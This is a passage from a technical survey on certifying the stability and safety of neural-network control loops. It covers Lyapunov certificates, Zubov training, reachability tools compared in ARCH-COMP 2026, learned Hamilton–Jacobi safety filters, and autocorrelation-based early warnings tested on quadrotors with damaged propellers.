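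Their simplest example shows why a falling V isn't enough to prove stability. The loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) is unstable because it doubles the error at every step. On the region |x| ≤ 0.5, take V = (x² − 4)²/5. Starting at x = 0.1, the state goes to 0.2 and then 0.4, while V goes from 3.18 to 3.14 to 2.95. V is positive and falls at every step, but it falls because it has a peak at the target, x = 0, where it should have a minimum.

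Earlier versions of the method guarded against this by solving another optimization problem to find a sublevel set inside the region, then checking that the set contained the target. Detailleur and colleagues offer two alternatives. One restricts the search to functions that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The other searches for V and a forward invariant region together, improving each in turn so that the certified region never shrinks.

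They tried the joint search on an unstable plant with two state variables and a limited control input. The policy had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and had learned to imitate 62,500 actions of a model predictive controller, which plans by optimizing its next actions. The search stopped after seven rounds. The certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller's optimization has a solution, but it included some states outside that set. The network provably recovers from those states, although the controller it imitated was not designed to handle them.

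A tanh network is harder to certify because tanh satisfies no polynomial equation. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) explains that bounding tanh instead lets the model produce several outputs for the same input, so V has to fall along all the resulting trajectories, including ones the real loop never follows. The paper introduces a substitute for tanh that polynomials can describe exactly, and extends the method to a class of recurrent networks. A policy already trained with tanh would first have to be approximated by one that uses the substitute.

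### Training the controller and certificate together

Ellipsoids and low-degree polynomials may fit the true region of attraction poorly. A neural network is a more flexible choice for V and can be trained alongside the policy. Training on sampled states can't prove that V decreases everywhere, so a verifier searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds one, the training program adds this counterexample to its data, adjusts both networks, and calls the verifier again. This loop, called counterexample-guided training, ends when the verifier proves that no violation remains.

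Many verifiers divide the state space into boxes and calculate bounds that hold throughout each one. In the one-neuron loop at k = 1.5, V = x² falls for positive x if 2x − 1.5 tanh(x) is positive. For x between 1 and 1.2, the first term is at least 2 and the second is at most 1.26, so this one calculation proves that V falls throughout the interval. For x between 0 and 2, the corresponding bounds are 0 and 1.45, which don't prove that the difference is positive. The verifier then splits the interval and calculates bounds for each part, a procedure called branch and bound.

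This simple scheme fails near the target. An interval that starts at zero is inconclusive however short it is. Close to zero, an interval passes only if its upper end is less than about a third larger than its lower end, so no finite number of intervals reaches the target. At k = 1.9 the upper end can be only about 5% larger, and covering the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 45 intervals instead of 8. A loop close to a bifurcation can therefore take more computation to verify, even though it is still stable.

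Several methods avoid the problem at the target. Hu and colleagues use the linearized dynamics to prove stability inside a small ball around the target equilibrium, and use dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, to check the rest of a bounded region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to the neural V, chosen so that V provably falls near the target. Their V is also positive by design, so they only have to verify the decrease condition.

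*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also uses network designs that guarantee a positive V, but for discrete-time systems. After training, its procedure extends the certified region beyond the training domain without retraining. *Hyperlyve* (Paré, 2026) describes a verifier for a V with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It divides the state space along the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. The method is sound and complete, meaning it accepts every valid V and no invalid ones.

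### Zubov's theorem

An ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only a small part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem characterizes the whole of it. Suppose that a function W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

where Ψ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Then the region is exactly the region of attraction.

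For example, the system x' = −x + x³ returns to zero if it starts with |x| below 1 and grows without bound if it starts with |x| above 1. With W = x², the left side of Zubov's equation is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), so the equation holds with Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 exactly at x = −1 and x = 1, the edges of the region where the system returns to zero.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a policy together with a network V that approximates such a function. Their training target for V is

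W(x) = tanh( a ∫ |x(t)|ᵖ dt )

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs along the whole trajectory that starts at x. It adds up the loop's distance from the target over time. If the trajectory never returns, the integral is infinite and W = 1. Simulating every trajectory to its end would be slow, so they simulate a short stretch, as little as 0.01 seconds, and use the network's own estimate for the rest.

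The policy's design guarantees that its action at the target holds the plant there. Li and colleagues tested controllers released with an earlier continuous-time method, and none met this condition. One that should have applied no force at the target applied a force of 0.37. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, so a proof of convergence to it could not be valid.

### Two-stage training

During the first stage, Li and colleagues follow the slope of V to collect one batch of training states inside the current estimate of the region of attraction and another where V is close to 1. If all the states lie outside the estimate, it tends to collapse toward the target, and if they all lie inside, nothing pushes it to grow. In higher dimensions, random sampling would put almost every state outside. For the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training domain.

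The training domain starts as a small box and grows too. At intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and expands the box to include the farthest states that the convergent trajectories reach. For the cart-pole, the box grew from ±0.4 in all four variables to ±4.8 in position, ±3.6 in angle and ±13.2 in both velocities. A fixed box would limit the certified region no matter how good the controller is.

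The second stage is counterexample-guided training. A gradient search looks for states where V fails to decrease, and further training removes these failures while roughly preserving the shape of V.

Both stages were necessary on the cart-pole and a six-state quadrotor. Counterexample-guided training alone never produced a working result, and neither did using both stages with random sampling. After the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory converged, but the search still found counterexamples to V in every run, so good performance in simulation does not show that a controller's certificate is valid.

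### What the verifier proved

Li and colleagues did the proof with an adapted version of α,β-CROWN, a program for verifying neural networks. It encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines over a box of inputs and carries these lines through the network to bound its output for every input in the box. In continuous time the Lyapunov condition involves ∇V, so the program must also bound the network's slopes. Li and colleagues derived tight bounds for the slopes of tanh and the similar sigmoid function.

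They also avoid proving anything at the target. They choose two levels, c₁ and c₂, and verify that V falls wherever it lies between them and that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box. This guarantees that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. In the systems with two or four state variables, this inner set took up less than 0.1% of the region's volume. When the program finds a counterexample near one of the levels, it shifts that level to exclude the counterexample and keeps the boxes it has already verified.

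| System | State variables | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems, two of them with two control limits each | 2 | V falls everywhere between the two levels | 3.0 to 3.9 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | V falls everywhere between the two levels | 76,443 seconds (21 hours) |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | One set is forward invariant | 209,504 seconds (58 hours) |
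| Planar aircraft and ducted fan | 6 | A search found no counterexample | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled trajectories converged | – |

On the two-dimensional systems, dReal took between 114 and 39,265 seconds, so the new verifier was about 30 to 10,000 times faster. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer.

The result for the six-state quadrotor is much weaker than the cart-pole result. The verifier checked only a thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. V falls throughout this band, so a continuous trajectory can't cross it to leave the set V ≤ 0.2. But the proof doesn't show where the trajectory goes inside the set. In the one-neuron loop at k = 2.5, for example, the set |x| ≤ 1 is also forward invariant, yet every state in it except zero ends up alternating. A gradient search found no violation in the rest of the quadrotor's region, which is encouraging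 but isn't a proof.

The second training stage didn't fully work for the twelve-state quadrotor, because longer searches often still found states where V did not decrease. Li and colleagues then sampled more than a million trajectories from the estimated region, and all of them converged. If the samples are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states in the region lead to failure. This also suggests that the policy may be sound and the problem may lie in V.

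### Discrete time and results from 2026

Discrete-time methods had already handled systems with six state variables. In Li and colleagues' comparison on the same planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues' method succeeded in all five training runs and Shi and colleagues' method in four of five. The discrete condition is easier to verify because it compares two values of V. The continuous condition multiplies the slopes of V by the plant's dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose.

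Li and colleagues' region for the quadrotor had about 150,000 times the volume of the larger of the two regions certified in discrete time, so it reached about seven times as far in each of the six dimensions. However, they checked their region only by searching for counterexamples, while the other methods were designed to provide formal proof.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that counterexample-guided training with exact verification scales to systems with six to twelve state variables. Such limits depend partly on how the plant is modeled. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires verifiers to prove that V decreases for a controlled planar quadrotor, but it replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate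 them. This removes the sines and cosines that make bounding difficult. A proof for the approximation would apply to the original equations only with a bound on the approximation error.

In 2026, Wei and colleagues went further in continuous time by limiting how steep the networks for V and the policy can be, which bounds the second and third derivatives of V. Within each box, the verifier evaluates V and its derivatives at the center and uses these bounds to cover the rest of the box. Verifying the decrease condition took about 506 seconds on a graphics processor for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, and about 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. Training and verification succeeded with all four random seeds for both systems.

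These proofs show that the state ends up in a neighborhood of the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target, because a disturbance keeps acting on the plants. The quadrotor's box of states was also about 20 to 60 times narrower in each variable than Li and colleagues', though the two quadrotors had different masses and dimensions. The certificate covers wind that accelerates the quadrotor sideways by at most 0.003 meters per second squared, or about 0.03% of gravity, so it doesn't cover an ordinary gust.

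Another approach doesn't require a single target state. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a policy together with a distance measure and proves that neighboring trajectories move closer together under that measure. This property, called contraction, rules out chaos among trajectories that stay in the verified region. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the method produced the policy, the distance measure and a verified ten-dimensional region in less than 10 minutes of training. It covers an entire box of states with 2ⁿ checks for n state variables, or 1,024 here, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Contraction alone doesn't keep a trajectory inside the region, so showing that it stays there requires a separate proof.

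## Can reachability analysis bound what a neural controller will do?

A Lyapunov certificate covers all future time, but a suitable V can be hard to find. Many safety questions concern only a short period, such as whether a car will keep its distance for the next five seconds. Reachability analysis addresses these by computing the reachable set, which is all the states the loop can occupy at a given time from a given set of starting states. Unlike a simulation, which follows one starting state, the reachable set accounts for every state in the starting set.

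### Propagating a set

Programs can rarely compute the exact reachable set, so they compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the controller acts at intervals, the program repeats two steps for each interval. It first encloses every action the network could choose for the states in the current set. It then encloses the plant's motion until the next reading, with each action held constant. The enclosure of the states at that reading is the starting set for the next interval.

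*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why the enclosure is sound. If the enclosure contains every true state at one step, it also contains every true state at the next, and so on to the end of the horizon. An enclosure that avoids the unsafe states therefore proves that the loop avoids them. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the verdict is "unknown", because the loop may never enter the overlap.

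### How a stable loop can seem to explode

The simplest enclosure is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. In the one-neuron loop at k = 1, x(t+1) = x(t) − tanh(x(t)). If the starting values of x range from −0.1 to 0.1, the neuron's output lies between −0.0997 and 0.0997. Interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges by pairing the largest x with the smallest output, so the box's half-width grows to 0.1 + 0.0997, or about 0.20, after one step and to about 0.40 after two. The true set shrinks to a half-width of about 0.0003 after one step.

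Naive interval arithmetic makes the box too wide because it treats x and tanh(x) as independent. For example, it includes the case where x = 0.1 and the tanh output is −0.0997, which only x = −0.1 can produce. Near the target, it multiplies the box's width by about 1 + k at every step, while the true factor is |1 − k|. The box therefore grows at every positive gain k, even when the loop is stable.

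The remedy is to keep track of the dependence. Write x = 0.1α, where α is an unknown number between −1 and 1. On this range tanh(x) differs from x by at most 0.00034, so the output is 0.1α + e, where |e| ≤ 0.00034. The next state is

0.1α − (0.1α + e) = −e

The α terms cancel, and the new half-width is 0.00034, almost exactly the true value.

A zonotope extends this notation to several state variables. It is the set of points

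c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

where c is the center, the g's are fixed vectors, and each α ranges from −1 to 1. A linear map changes only c and the g's, so zonotopes carry linear motion without error.

Enclosing the reachable states in boxes can greatly overestimate them, even for a simple rotation. If we rotate a square by 45 degrees and enclose the result in an upright box, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight such steps, each starting from the previous box, the original square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This accumulation of error is called the wrapping effect.

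Other representations keep more of the dependence in nonlinear systems. Polynomial zonotopes allow products of the α's, so the set can be curved. A Taylor model writes each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the error. Linear bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, gives bounds that are linear functions of the network's input, so a program can combine them with the plant's equations and keep cancellations like the one above.

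### The limits of a Taylor polynomial

Every nonlinear function still needs a polynomial approximation with an error bound, and most programs use the Taylor polynomial at the center of the set. For tanh(x) centered at zero, the Taylor series converges only when |x| is below π/2, or about 1.57, because tanh is infinite at ±iπ/2. Xie and Alanwar proved that on a wider set, raising the polynomial's degree eventually makes the error larger. For a neuron tanh(wy), the limit on |y| is π/(2|w|), so the series for a steep neuron converges only on a narrow set near its switching point.

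They replaced the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval instead of a single point. For the sigmoid function, which ranges from 0 to 1, the worst error between −4 and 4 at degree 10 was 3.46 with the Taylor polynomial and 0.00044 with the Chebyshev polynomial.

The benefit was smaller in closed loops, where other errors also accumulate. On a benchmark with a cart, a spring and a rotating arm under neural control, the new method handled starting sets 25% to 67% wider. For a neural cruise controller, the improvement was 5%. On two test systems without a trained network, the new method produced a proof for one of the starting sets tested, where the verdict had been "unknown". The Taylor enclosures had blown up after 17 and 21 of the 100 steps.

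### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such programs on control loops with trained networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four programs. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and immrax combines linear bounds with intervals or polytopes.

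The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Most starting sets are narrow. A simulated car, for example, starts within a square 0.05 units wide. The horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

Some benchmarks have several versions, with different controllers or starting conditions. CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified 14 versions and falsified seven, meaning they found a starting condition from which the system violates the requirement. JuliaReach verified 11 and falsified four. The results list four versions as verified and two as falsified for immrax, but the accompanying text describes one of those two, attitude control, as verified.

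The table gives the time each program took to verify a selection of the benchmarks. A dash means that the results list no entry.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
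| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

### One benchmark step by step

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2 meters per second squared. The state consists of each car's position, speed and acceleration. At the start, the leading car is 79 to 100 meters ahead and travels at about 32 meters per second, while the following car travels at about 30. The gap must stay above 10 meters plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, a total of about 52 meters at the start.

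The policy is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It takes the following car's speed, the gap, the relative speed and two fixed settings, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The program repeats the two steps of set propagation for 50 of these intervals, enclosing first the possible acceleration commands and then the motion of both cars. If the smallest possible gap exceeds the largest possible required gap throughout, the program has proved the requirement for every starting state in the set.

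All four programs did so, and immrax took 0.12 seconds. The benchmark tolerates a lot of overestimation. According to its equations, the leading car slows to about 23 meters per second in five seconds. Even if the following car held its speed, the gap would be at least 67 meters. The proof applies only to this braking command, so a harder stop would need a new calculation.

### Where the programs failed

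The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the docking target. In CORA's simulations the motion looked stable, but its computed enclosure of the reachable states grew explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The thin safety margin probably also contributes, because at one corner of the starting set the spacecraft moves at 0.396 meters per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach verified the benchmark when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

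The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds takes 500 steps, each of which can add overestimation. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting volume.

Splitting the starting set can help because each part is narrower. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts, which explains much of its long running time. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six variables whose starting values vary.

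The quadrotor proofs address an easier problem than the Lyapunov results of Li and colleagues, who could not certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The proofs cover only five seconds, and the aircraft starts with no tilt or rotation.

Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. CORA verified the navigation network trained this way about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points, although both have the same architecture.

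How a program models sampling can also change whether a controller passes verification. In the benchmarks, the controller holds each action until its next reading, but immrax models it as responding continuously. On the single pendulum, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum misses the required range of angles, while the other three programs proved that the sampled controller always meets the requirement.

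Verdicts barely changed from 2025 to 2026. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed, with its time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which included a fifth program, NNV, that did not compete in 2026.

### Working backward from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from failures to find the states that lead to them. The engineer chooses a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at failed ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a loop with a fixed policy, V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the trajectory that starts at x at time t and runs to the end of the horizon, T. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which the loop fails within the horizon.

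In discrete time, V can be computed backward from V(x, T) = l(x):

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(F(x), t+1) )

where F(x) is the next state. Suppose that the one-neuron loop at k = 2.5 fails when |x| reaches 0.8, and let l(x) = 0.8 − |x|. Starting from 0.10, |x| reaches 0.75 after six steps and 0.84 after seven. The value of this start is therefore 0.05 for a six-step horizon and −0.04 for a seven-step one. The same start is safe over one horizon and unsafe over the other.

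In continuous time, V solves a differential equation:

min( ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V ) = 0

Here H is the lowest value of ∇V·f over all possible disturbances, which is the worst case. If the policy isn't fixed, H is also computed using the best available action at each state, so V describes what an ideal controller could avoid rather than what a particular trained policy will do.

The standard solvers compute V on a grid of states, which is practical only for a few state variables. But they avoid the wrapping effect because they don't enclose the reachable set in a box or zonotope.

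*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compared the two approaches on a simulated rover whose neural controller receives inaccurate position and heading estimates. The grid method used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's possible actions at each grid point, then solved for V. NNV's backward reachable tube was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

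They also checked the predictive controller that a rover network had learned to imitate, by running 10,000 simulations from each grid point with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors seldom combine in the worst possible way. The grid method found those states and produced the error sequences that lead to a collision.

### Learned value functions

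DeepReach (2021) replaces the grid with a neural network. It trains the network to approximate V by sampling states and times and reducing the residual, the amount by which the network violates the differential equation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the network's form makes V equal l at the end of the horizon, and that training then works backward in time. The resulting V can serve as a safety filter, which overrides another controller when V falls to zero.

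A small average residual doesn't guarantee that V is correct everywhere. DeepReach also penalizes errors in both directions equally, although overestimating V is worse because it can make an unsafe state look safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training to push the residual to the cautious side by a margin ε. It proves that the exact solution of the shifted equation never exceeds the true V and lies below it by at most ε times the remaining time.

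On a collision-avoidance problem with two aircraft and six state variables, DeepReach misclassified 1.23% of unsafe states as safe, and ConDR misclassified only 0.06%. But the collision rate improved much less: in runs that Givens and colleagues started from known safe states with a learned pursuer, aircraft collided 9.8% of the time with DeepReach's filter and 7.8% with ConDR's. The filter steers by the slope of V, so errors in the slope can make it steer badly even when the network classifies nearly every state correctly.

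On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, 8.5% of runs without a filter ended in a collision, compared with 8.1% with DeepReach's filter and 5.2% with ConDR's. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because no one could verify that the starting states were safe. The theorem also doesn't fully apply to the trained networks, because they violated its conditions at 1% to 3% of sampled states.

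Accuracy averaged over the whole state space can hide errors at the boundary of the safe set. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a system with 40 state variables and a known solution. With MPC-DeepReach, which adds training data from planned trajectories, only 0.25% of the states predicted to be safe failed. Lee and colleagues then compared the predicted and true boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices. On 72 of them, the predicted boundary had the wrong number of curves, and on nine it was missing.

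Their own method computes V one time slice at a time, backward from the end of the horizon. It always found a boundary and had the wrong number of curves on 27 slices, but 3.04% of the states it predicted to be safe failed. An engineer choosing between the two methods would have to decide which kind of error matters more.

Formal proof is possible if a verifier can bound the residual everywhere, not just at sampled points. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses such a bound to compute two sets, one guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and one guaranteed to lie inside it. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic certificate instead. Its method computes a conservative safe region before deployment and refines it locally while the system runs. This improved success rates in simulated drone racing.

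### Uncertain parameters and bifurcations

A program can cover a range of parameter values, such as payloads or gains, in one calculation. It adds the parameter p to the state with p' = 0 and starts from a set that includes the whole range. JuliaReach treated an unknown acceleration error in the simulated car this way. The proof covers any constant error in the range, but not an error that varies during the run. Treating p as a disturbance would cover variation too, but the enclosure would usually be larger.

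Another option is to repeat the calculation at many parameter values. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 meters per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a hand-designed law with two gains steers the aircraft.

They proved that, with the original gains, the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors fall within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors seen in testing. When they widened the bounds to cover 99.7%, the original gains failed, but other combinations of gains remained safe. If the gain on sideways position was too high, the aircraft overcorrected and left the runway.

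The resulting map of safe and unsafe gains resembles a bifurcation diagram, but its boundary shows where the worst errors can push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds, not where steady taxiing loses stability. An aircraft past a Hopf bifurcation might weave from side to side without leaving the runway, and estimation errors might push an aircraft off the runway even if its equilibrium is stable.

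Reachability analysis over a finite horizon can also miss a bifurcation that has already happened. In the fold example, x' = p − x², no equilibrium exists at p = −0.0025, but a state that starts at 0.05 only drifts to about −0.01 in 20 time units. A proof that x stays above −0.1 for those 20 units would succeed, even though x diverges to minus infinity after about 47 units.

A finite calculation can bound behavior for all future time if the enclosure at some later step lies inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies again from there. In the one-neuron loop, every state with |x| ≤ 0.5 stays in that range after one step for any k between 0 and 2.1, so an error that starts within 0.5 never exceeds it. This bound holds even past the flip at k = 2, but the calculation doesn't show that the flip occurs.

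Even a proof for all future time covers only the chosen starting set. In the nose-gear model that Sharma and colleagues studied, straight rolling and a separate shimmy are both stable at 50 meters per second. A proof that covers only starting states close to straight rolling would be correct but would not reveal the shimmy. To find it, the engineer would need a starting set large enough to include states that lead to it, and a larger set makes an "unknown" verdict more likely.

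## Can measurements alone warn of approaching instability?

Continuation, Lyapunov certificates and reachability analysis all need a model of the plant, and the plant can change after the engineer has built the model. Once a propeller chips or a bearing wears, a proof about the original machine may no longer apply. Engineers therefore want to detect a loss of stability from the loop's sensor data.

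Most attempts rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears many kinds of bifurcation. In the fold example, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.1 as p falls from 1 to 0.0025. One could measure this rate by pushing the system and timing its return, but noise constantly disturbs every real loop, so recording the response to that noise is enough. The method is common in ecology and climate science, where good models are scarce. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues illustrated it on simulated ecological data in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012).

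### Autocorrelation and variance

Let x be the distance from a stable equilibrium, sampled at regular intervals. For small disturbances in one state variable,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where a is the multiplier. Suppose that each random kick is independent of the earlier ones and has variance s². Squaring both sides and averaging gives an equation for the variance V of x:

V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²)

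If we instead multiply both sides by x(t) and average, the average of x(t+1)x(t) is aV. Dividing by V gives the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1), the correlation of the signal with itself one sample earlier, so AC1 equals a. We can therefore estimate the multiplier from a recording of x, without an equation for the plant.

The table applies these formulas to the fold, sampled every 0.1 time units, and to the one-neuron loop, where a = 1 − k.

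| System | Setting | AC1 | Variance of x divided by noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold at p = 0 | p = 1 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| | p = 0.25 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| | p = 0.0025 | 0.99 | 50 |
| Flip at k = 2 | k = 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| | k = 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| | k = 1.9 | −0.9 | 5.3 |
| | k = 1.99 | −0.99 | 50 |

The growing variance is also dangerous. If the kicks have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of x in the fold example rises from 0.017 to 0.07 as p falls from 1 to 0.0025. Over the same range, the distance to the edge of the region of attraction shrinks from 2 to 0.1. Noise will therefore probably tip the system before p reaches zero.

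### AC1 doesn't always rise to 1

Critical slowing down is often described as AC1 approaching 1 at a tipping point. In the one-neuron loop, AC1 instead falls toward −1 as the flip approaches, so an alarm set to go off at +0.9 would not trigger. If the data logger stored only every second reading, however, AC1 would be a², which rises from 0.25 at k = 1.5 to 0.81 at k = 1.9.

The sampling interval also affects AC1 before a fold. If we sample the fold example every 10 time units instead of every 0.1, AC1 is nearly zero at p = 1 and only 0.37 at p = 0.0025. If we sample every 0.001 units, AC1 starts at 0.998 and can barely rise.

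Before a Hopf bifurcation, disturbances oscillate as they decay. If they decay at rate r and oscillate at angular frequency ω, then in the simplest case the AC1 for a sampling interval h is

AC1 = e^(−rh) cos(ωh)

At the bifurcation, the decay rate r is zero and the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) equals cos(ωh), where ω is the angular frequency of the oscillation and h is the sampling interval. AC1 is then 0.97 at 25 samples per cycle but zero at four. The variance, however, grows in proportion to 1/r at any sampling rate.

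Real signals also contain slow trends, such as a pilot's commands, which raise AC1 whether or not the loop is close to instability. Analysts remove these trends by subtracting a moving average, but this also changes AC1. For example, subtracting the average of the current sample and the two before it from a random walk (a = 1) reduces its AC1 to 0.4. The same filter doesn't change the AC1 of a steady oscillation, which is cos(ωh). With such a short average, a reading well above 0.4 is more likely to come from an oscillation, or from other filters in the system, than from a slow return to equilibrium.

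An AC1 reading is hard to interpret on its own, but it becomes useful when compared with earlier readings from the same machine that were processed in the same way.

### Flying with damaged propellers

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested the method on quadrotors, working with ecologists from Wageningen on the first study. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) cut 10% or 15% off the blades of one propeller at a time. A hand-designed controller that relies on accelerometers flew the quadrotor. Blade damage makes the aircraft vibrate, the accelerometers pick up the vibration, and the controller overcorrects. At about 30% damage, the quadrotor consistently lost control and shot upward with its rotor speeds oscillating. In demanding maneuvers, this sometimes happened at 15%.

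The data come from 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with intact propellers, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15% damage. The tasks were hovering, flying circles at two speeds, and flying between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The researchers used each rotor's measured speed as the signal because it shows what the controller is doing and also drives the aircraft. They sampled it 500 times a second, subtracted a three-sample moving average, and computed AC1 over a sliding window of 300 samples, or 0.6 seconds. They then took the median AC1 for each rotor in each flight.

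The median AC1 of a flight with 10% damage exceeded that of an undamaged flight with probability 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the probability was 0.76. The typical increase in AC1 was 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%.

These changes are small. For a simple signal with an AC1 near 0.5, an estimate from one 300-sample window has a standard error of about 0.05, which is too large to reveal either increase. Using all of the roughly 100 separate windows in a flight lowers the standard error to about 0.005.

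These probabilities also show that the method is far from a reliable alarm. If the damaged and undamaged medians follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set so that 5% of undamaged medians trigger it would catch about 26% of the medians at 15% damage and 9% at 10%. Van Beers and colleagues pooled all four rotors because in practice nobody would know which propeller was damaged, but pooling weakens the signal. In one set of flights they show in detail, most of the increase came from the damaged rotor.

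The 247 flights exclude any that ended in a crash, and some maneuvers at 15% damage failed so often that few or no successful flights remained. The sample therefore leaves out the least stable flights, which probably makes the effect of damage look smaller than it was. However, the statistical tests treat the four rotors of one aircraft in one flight as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

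Damage to a rear propeller had more effect than damage to a front one, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.70 respectively at 15% damage. Van Beers and colleagues attribute this to the battery, which sits toward the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. The left rear motor also ran 5°C hotter than the others, which suggests a fault. A standard model of a symmetric quadrotor would include neither effect.

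They repeated the experiment with a similar quadrotor that ran different flight software and relied less on its accelerometers. This quadrotor tolerated more damage before becoming unstable, and a human pilot could keep it hovering with 55% of a blade missing. Its AC1 also rose with damage.

### Wind

With the fan on, it was hard to tell whether an increase in AC1 came from 10% damage or from the wind, but the effect of 15% damage was still visible.

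The formula AC1 = a assumes that each kick is independent of the last, but gusts last longer than one sample. If the noise has a lag-1 autocorrelation of b and its memory fades by the same factor at each step, then

AC1 = (a + b)/(1 + ab)

A loop with a = 0.5 has an AC1 of 0.5 in independent noise. In gusts with b = 0.5, its AC1 rises to 0.8, which a much less stable loop would have in independent noise. The formula is symmetric in a and b, so AC1 alone cannot distinguish correlation caused by the loop from correlation caused by the wind.

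Variance can rise because noise gets stronger, even if stability hasn't changed. Doubling the amplitude of independent noise multiplies the variance by four but leaves AC1 unchanged. If variance rises while AC1 stays the same, stronger noise is therefore a more likely explanation than a loss of stability.

### Tests with a known distance to instability

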